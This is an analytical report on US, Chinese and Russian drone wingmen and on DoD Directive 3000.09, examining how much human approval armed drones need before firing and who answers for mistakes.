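A Valkyrie and its F-35 may also have to use different bases. Many Marine F-35s can take off from a short strip and land vertically. The new Valkyrie, which has landing gear so that it can fly more often, can still take off from a launcher but needs a runway to land. If the two aircraft used different bases, the pilot would have to take control of the drone after they met in the air. Shadforth said the service would be interested in later drones that didn't need runways of 7,000 to 10,000 feet.

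### The Navy's more independent drone

On 31 August 2026 the Navy asked companies for ideas for a CCA that could fly from aircraft carriers. It wants the drone to fly and carry out its mission autonomously from launch through recovery, and to be able to work alone, with other drones or with crewed aircraft. *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) concluded that the drone would not depend on a crewed aircraft "continuously supervising its actions", and compared it to the X-47B, an experimental combat drone that the Navy flew from carriers in the 2010s and then abandoned.

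The weapons requirement supports their reading. The Navy's drone must be able to carry four external weapons of up to 2,500 pounds each, or 10,000 pounds in all. The main load of an Air Force CCA will probably be two AIM-120 missiles, which weigh about 700 pounds together. A drone with the Navy's load could carry out a strike itself instead of carrying a few extra missiles for a fighter.

DefenseScoop's *Navy kicks off search for first increment of CCA drones* describes the same request as a search for a loyal wingman to support existing fighters. That description is also fair, since the Navy's text describes "collaborative manned-unmanned operations". The Navy seems to want a drone that can fly with a crewed lead aircraft but doesn't always need one.

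Distance is a good reason for that. In July the Navy had described carrier drones that could attack at least 1,000 nautical miles from the ship, according to Trevithick, in *Navy Wants 1,000 Mile Combat Radius For Carrier Based Tactical Drone Fleets*. That is 1,852 km. The greatest distance for a direct radio link is roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√drone height + √antenna height)

with both heights in metres. For a drone at 12,000 metres and a ship's antenna at 40 metres, this gives 4.12 × (109.5 + 6.3), or about 477 km. The drone would fly roughly the last three-quarters of its outward trip beyond direct contact with the carrier. Its controllers would need a satellite or a relay aircraft, or a fighter crew would have to go with it.

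Naval News' *US Navy RFI Details Plans for Carrier-Based Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* reports that the drones will mainly fly missions too dangerous or too distant for crewed fighters. A crewed lead is least likely to be close by on these missions, and if a drone flying alone loses its satellite link, nobody nearby can approve a change of target. But if a fighter always has to accompany the drone, the drone's extra range is of little use.

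The request calls for compatibility with the MD-5, the carrier-based station from which sailors will control the MQ-25, the Navy's tanker drone. A fighter pilot could share control of the CCAs. William Toti, who was performing the duties of the Navy's under secretary, told senators in November 2026 that CCAs could work with the F-35 before the Navy's next fighter arrived. *Navy CCA Plans Will Not Wait For F/A-XX Next Generation Fighter* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Navy, Marines and Air Force have agreed on compatible control systems so that a crew from one service can direct another's drone.

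All this is still a plan, and Toti called the Navy's programmes "still nascent". The Navy wants two prototypes, with a first flight within two years of a contract and carrier certification within three. It is aiming for about $30 million per drone, double the figure officials gave in 2024. That price is hard to reconcile with Toti's talk of "low-cost, attritable assets".

### China's two-seat fighter

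A two-seat version of China's J-20 stealth fighter first appeared in photographs in 2021. Many analysts think the second crew member will direct drones. Chinese state television encouraged the idea with an animation of the fighter leading a group of drones. At a Beijing parade in September 2025, the two-seater flew overhead while trucks carried several types of jet drone.

One of those types was the GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing. Newdick and Rogoway describe it as very mature, adapted for use on ships, and able to operate alone or with crewed aircraft. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released a video of a GJ-11 flying with a J-20 and a J-16D, an electronic warfare jet.

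The video is better evidence than the parade, because a drone on a truck may be a mock-up. But flying in formation doesn't show who controls the drone. The American CCAs that flew beside F-35s in the summer of 2026 received no commands from them, and film of those flights would have looked much the same. China has not said publicly who assigns the GJ-11 its tasks or who would authorise it to fire.

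The second seat is still some evidence that the jet is meant to lead drones. Other stealth fighters in service have one seat, and adding another takes up space that could hold fuel. The second person could direct drones while the pilot flies, as Apache gunners do, but could instead be there to train new pilots or run electronic warfare equipment. A Chinese crew may well be able to lead drones, but China has no public test comparable to Australia's or to the F-22 flight.

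### Russia's lost S-70

The S-70 Okhotnik is a large Russian flying-wing drone. In September 2019 Russia's defence ministry released video of one flying with a Su-57 fighter and said the drone would extend the fighter's radar coverage. The video did not show the pilot giving the drone orders.

On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine filmed one jet shooting down another. The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory, and photographs of it matched the S-70 drone. They also appeared to show parts of a glide bomb, which suggests the drone was on a combat mission or a test with live weapons. The attacker was almost certainly Russian, and many analysts identified it as a Su-57.

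The usual explanation is that Russia lost control of the drone and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Russia has not confirmed this. The fighter approached closely from behind, so its pilot could probably identify the drone, which makes a mistake less likely. The drone's path into Ukrainian-held airspace also fits a loss of control. Neither fact shows whether the cause was jamming, a broken radio or a software fault.

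If the explanation is right, a crewed fighter beside the drone was not enough to regain control. The pilot would have needed a working link and the authority to use it, and the drone's flight controls would have had to respond. A lost link alone should have triggered the drone's programmed response, so either that response failed or something else was wrong. For example, a drone with a bad navigation signal could follow its instructions to return home but fly the wrong way.

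Shooting the drone down stopped it but gave Ukraine the wreckage. The shootdown was possible only because an armed fighter was close enough and its pilot was free to chase the drone. A pilot leading several drones in a fight may not be free to chase one.

A flight termination system, which test ranges often require, can bring down a drone without a fighter having to shoot it down. Some systems act on a radio command, which jamming could block. Others need no radio link because they act automatically when the drone leaves a set area. However, they rely on the drone's navigation, so an error could destroy a drone that is still inside the area or let one that has left it keep flying.

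## Who decides to fire

The US Air Force promises that a human operator will decide on every weapon release by a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). But Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, does not require a person to approve every shot, and it allows weapons that choose their own targets if they pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption. A CCA fired its first missile in July 2026, on an operator's order, but the Air Force has not explained how much of an attack the software may carry out after such an order.

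### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012, amended it in 2017, and replaced it in January 2023 with a new *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, annotated the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and called it the first major update. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new version revised the policy without radically changing it.

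The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each attack, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase did not appear in the first version, and it is not in the second either. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explained that the policy only sets out which weapons need extra scrutiny before anyone develops them.

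The directive's main standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where a weapon operates. That flexibility is useful in a policy covering both guided missiles and armed drones, but it also lets a programme meet the standard without requiring a person to approve each shot.

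The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target.

| Class | What the operator does | What the software may do | Example with a CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target or a specific group of targets | Find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot, guide the missile | The pilot picks one enemy fighter and the drone attacks it |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon | Select targets and attack them | The pilot sends the drone to attack any enemy fighter in an area |
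| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, and can step in to stop an attack | Select targets and attack them | The same order, but the pilot watches and can call off each attack |

A semi-autonomous weapon can choose when to fire, provided a person has chosen the target. That person can choose a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not just a type of target. A weapon ordered to attack any aircraft of a certain model is autonomous.

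A missile that finds its target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous under the directive if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that it will detect only the selected targets. The AIM-120, for example, switches on its own radar late in flight.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, so it doesn't cover a CCA that carries only sensors, even if another aircraft fires because of its data.

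### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development: the department's under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before it enters service, this time with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research.

At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. They also check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or get further instructions. At the second review, they look at results from tests under realistic conditions and at whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended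 ways.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed craft against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and fire only at materiel, meaning equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones, again firing only at materiel
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

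The U.S. Air Force describes CCAs as semi-autonomous, which would exempt them from senior review. But the exemption ends if a software update adds an autonomous mode, even one that pilots are told to leave off. Field commanders need senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that would require such a review.

These limits matter because the same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator's decision. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly complete an attack alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A CCA's class may similarly depend more on its settings and orders than on what its software could do.

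The exemption for defending crewed craft could give a wingman some freedom to fire. A CCA that shoots down an enemy missile heading for an F-22 is protecting a crewed aircraft from a sudden attack, and the missile is equipment, so supervised software could perhaps do this without a senior review. Shooting down the fighter that launched the missile would be much harder to fit under the exemption, because that fighter has a pilot.

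It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason, according to ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. That requirement covers waivers but not exemptions, so the department can treat a CCA as exempt from review without announcing it.

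### Plans to change the rules in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic argued publicly, partly over the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* linked concern over the order's timing to the Pentagon's recent use of AI in large operations, including those in Venezuela and Iran.

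The deadline was 3 September. That week, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, was still urging the Pentagon to use the update to secure human control. The Pentagon had published no new version by early December, so the 2023 text remained the public rule.

The memorandum gives little indication of what will change. It calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that "respect the chain of command". CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets it as making the military chain of command accountable for AI, with no role for outside regulators. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, concerned that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit the human judgment of commanders and operators.

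A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would make the review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need human supervision, a way for people to intervene or end an attack, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces that phrase to a provision from Senator Mark Kelly.

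Even this draft would not require a person to approve every shot. A pilot who supervises a drone and can stop it meets the supervision requirement without choosing its targets. The draft also relies on DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### The first missile shot

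The Air Force prepared for the YFQ-44A's first shot in stages. Early in 2026 the drone carried inert missiles so testers could check how it handled. They then tested the data link between the aircraft and the weapon, and confirmed in simulation that the drone carried out operators' commands precisely. On 15 July the service announced that the drone had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert.

Anduril's Mark Shushnar gave the order of events in a statement quoted by Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*:

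1. The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base.
2. Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, meaning data on the target's position and movement.
3. An operator ordered the drone to engage the target.
4. The drone fired the missile "as instructed".

The target existed only as data, unlike the aircraft that the Australian and Turkish drones had hit. The American shot shows that an operator's order can pass through the drone's software to a real missile. But it is not evidence of how well the drone finds or identifies an enemy, because the drone received a ready-made track.

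Neither Anduril nor the Air Force said where the operator was or what information the operator saw before giving the order. Shushnar called the shot a "beyond-line-of-sight strike", which could describe either the distance to the target or the operator's link to the drone. No fighter pilot had yet directed a CCA in flight, so the operator was probably on the ground.

Accounts also differ on whether the missile was live. An Air Force spokesperson said it was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) said it looked live because a photograph showed a yellow band, which marks an explosive warhead. The spokesperson was in a better position to know, and the photograph was too poor to identify even the version of the missile. A warhead would not have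 changed the test of the operator's control.

### Three meanings of a human decision

Two statements in the Air Force's release seem at first to conflict. The service promises that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release them. But Gen. Dale White says the tests showed that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

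Whether the statements conflict depends on what the person decides. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Launch approval.** The pilot approves each missile just before the drone fires it.
- **Target approval.** The pilot chooses an enemy aircraft, and the software decides when to fire at it.
- **Area approval.** The pilot sets an area, a type of target and a time window, such as any enemy fighter in a 40 km box during the next ten minutes. The software chooses the targets and fires.

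| | "Will not autonomously employ weapons" | "Autonomously within pilot-defined parameters" | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch approval | Compatible | Compatible, if the software only carries out the steps of the launch | Semi-autonomous; exempt from senior review |
| Target approval | Compatible only if ordering the attack counts as deciding to release | Compatible | Semi-autonomous; exempt from senior review |
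| Area approval | Not compatible | Compatible with the words | Autonomous; needs senior review, an exemption or a waiver |

White was probably describing launch approval or target approval. A firing sequence usually means steps such as checking the range, turning towards the target, passing the target's position to the missile and releasing the missile. In the July test, the operator also ordered an attack on a particular target. The "parameters" could then be a maximum range or a safe height.

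But the phrase could also cover area approval, since a pilot can define an area, a target type and a time as parameters. The Air Force could remove the doubt by stating that the software may never choose the target.

It is unclear from the July shot whether CCAs use launch approval or target approval. The operator ordered the drone to "engage", but Shushnar did not say whether it fired at once or waited for the software to choose a moment. A delay could be important in combat, because a pilot who has approved a target may learn something new before the drone fires.

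The directive permits all three, although area approval normally needs the senior review. On a plain reading, the Air Force's promise is therefore stricter. It is also easier to change, because a later Air Force leader could drop it without rewriting the directive.

### An engagement in 133 seconds

Suppose a CCA and an unknown aircraft are 80 km apart and flying straight at each other at 300 metres per second each. They close at 600 metres per second and will meet in

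80,000 m ÷ 600 m/s ≈ 133 seconds

The illustrative timeline below assumes that the pilot must approve the launch, the drone fires from 50 km away, and its missile averages 1,000 metres per second. The missile and target close at 1,300 metres per second, so the missile arrives in about 38 seconds. The missile's own radar takes over guidance when it is 15 km from the target.

| Time | Distance between aircraft | Event | What a jammed link removes |
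|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 80 km | **Detection:** the drone picks up an aircraft | The pilot's view of the new track |
| 0–30 s | 80–62 km | **Identification:** the software works out what it is | Help from the pilot and other aircraft |
| 30–45 s | 62–53 km | **Approval:** the pilot studies the track and agrees to the launch | The approval |
| 45–50 s | 53–50 km | **Abort before launch:** the pilot can still cancel | The chance to cancel |
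| 50 s | 50 km | **Launch** | Nothing, if the order has already arrived |
| 50–77 s | 50–34 km | **Abort after launch:** possible only if the pilot can redirect the missile through the drone | Any chance to redirect it |
| 77 s | 34 km | The missile's own radar takes over | Nothing; in this example it is too late to redirect it |
| 88 s | 27 km | The missile reaches the target | Nothing |
| 133 s | 0 km | The aircraft would have met | Nothing |

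The pilot gets only 15 of the 133 seconds to decide. The drone could wait longer, but every ten seconds brings the two aircraft 6 km closer, and the other aircraft may have missiles too. If the other aircraft fired a similar missile from 50 km away, that missile would reach the drone at about 88 seconds.

If four drones request approval simultaneously at the 30-second mark, and the requests are answered one at a time, taking ten seconds each, the last drone gets its answer at 70 seconds, when its target is 38 km away.

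The effect of jamming depends on what the pilot has approved. If the pilot must approve the launch and the link fails at 40 seconds, the drone can't fire. This prevents an unapproved attack, but it also lets the enemy disarm the drone by jamming the link.

With target approval, the pilot might approve the attack at 45 seconds and let the software wait for a better shot. If jamming then starts at 46 seconds, the drone can still fire. The pilot may learn two seconds later that the target is a friendly aircraft and have no way to stop the attack. With area approval, the drone can find and attack targets without any link, even though the pilot who was supposed to supervise it can't do so without one.

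One safeguard is for the pilot's approval of a target to expire, for example after 20 seconds. The drone would then need new approval to fire. If the link were jammed, it couldn't get that approval and would hold fire. This fits the directive, which lists jamming among the causes of failure that designers must plan for and requires a weapon to stop or get further instructions if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. A short time limit reduces the harm from outdated information but restores some of the enemy's advantage from jamming. The Air Force has not published any such limit for CCAs.

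### The comparison with missiles

Human Rights Watch objects to autonomous weapons on ethical, legal and security grounds, and considers the directive an inadequate response to those concerns. Defenders can reply that software has guided missiles to their targets for decades. The AIM-120, for example, makes its final corrections without human input. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, which arguably made it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

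The comparison with a missile is a good defence of target approval. In the example, the missile flies for 38 seconds towards an aircraft that a person chose. A drone with target approval also acts against a target that a person approved, but it may take longer to fire, which leaves more time for the situation to change.

The comparison is a poor defence of area approval because a drone could search its box for the full ten minutes and attack an aircraft that nobody had seen when the pilot gave the order. The Harpy is a closer match, but it attacks radars, which it can identify by the signals they transmit. An aircraft's radar or infrared image may not show whether it is an enemy, a friend or an airliner.

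### When approval becomes a formality

A pilot with 15 seconds to judge a request, while flying a fighter and perhaps avoiding a missile, may approve whatever the software recommends. Automation bias makes this more likely, and so does the timing of the consequences. If the pilot refuses, the drone may be shot down within a minute, while a wrong approval may not be discovered until after the flight.

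Defenders can answer that people make many of the important decisions before the request reaches the pilot. Commanders set the rules of engagement, which state when crews may use force, and planners can keep drones out of airspace that friendly or civilian aircraft use. The pilot then has fewer possibilities to consider.

This is a strong reply as long as the facts behind those limits hold. In a case Just Security describes, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Aircraft scatter much faster. A fighter flying at 300 metres per second covers 18 km in a minute, so a flight of four approved for attack could soon be spread among other aircraft.

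Exercises could test whether pilots' approval prevents mistaken attacks. Testers could mix requests to attack friendly or civilian aircraft with valid ones and count how many of the bad requests pilots refuse. If pilots approve most of the bad requests, requiring their approval before launch adds delay but little safety.

### The drone's picture of the target

A pilot can decide only on the information available. When the drone is far ahead, the pilot may see nothing of the target except a symbol on a tablet. If the software has labelled an airliner as a bomber, even a careful pilot may approve the attack.

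CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count, and be regulated, as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap for unarmed drones, which the directive does not cover even though their reports can lead to a shot. It could also bring a great deal of ordinary military software under weapons rules, so the department would have to decide how directly a program must influence a shot to count as a weapon system.

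Defenders can point out that fighter pilots already shoot at aircraft they can't see, using radar and reports from others. A flight lead also trusts a human wingman's report of an enemy without checking the wingman's radar.

A pilot's trust in a wingman depends on more than the wingman's accuracy. A human wingman can explain a doubt over the radio, notice that the situation makes no sense, and refuse an order to fire. Software can show a confidence figure, but a pilot can rely on it only if testing shows that the figure roughly matches how often the software is right. Human wingmen also tend to make different mistakes, while a fault in one program can affect every drone that runs it. But software doesn't get tired or frightened, and engineers can correct a fault across the whole fleet.

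The directive addresses part of the problem by requiring data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A pilot can't audit anything in 15 seconds, so most of that work has to happen before or after the flight. During the flight, a second source of data would help more. In the Australian shot, a crewed fighter identified the target before the drone fired. Requiring this for CCAs would let the pilot check the drone's data, but the fighter might have to fly closer to the enemy or switch on its radar.

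### Who answers for a mistake

Under the directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Software cannot be held legally responsible, so after an unlawful or mistaken attack, investigators would have to look at the people involved. They might include the pilot who approved the shot, the commander who set the rules, the officials who accepted the software and the engineers who wrote it.

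Armed forces faced a version of this problem before CCAs, when Apaches and Gray Eagles worked together on Hellfire shots, but investigators could at least ask the drone's operator what he or she had seen. If software supplied the target, investigators would have to use recorded data to work out why the software had identified it as a target.

With launch approval, responsibility starts with the pilot, who knew about the attack and could have refused it. With area approval, the pilot may not know about the attack until it is over, and more of the responsibility moves to whoever set the area and the target type. Target approval falls between these, and responsibility is especially unclear when the situation changes after the order. In the case of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation would be responsible for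 an unlawful attack on a tank found later.

Defenders can reply that investigators already trace accidents with guided missiles to the crew, maintenance or design. Investigators need good records to do this. The Senate draft would require such records and create a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With these, investigators could establish that a drone had mislabelled an aircraft and that the pilot had approved the attack eight seconds later. They would still have to judge whether a reasonable pilot, using software that the Air Force had tested and accepted, should have noticed the mistake in that time.
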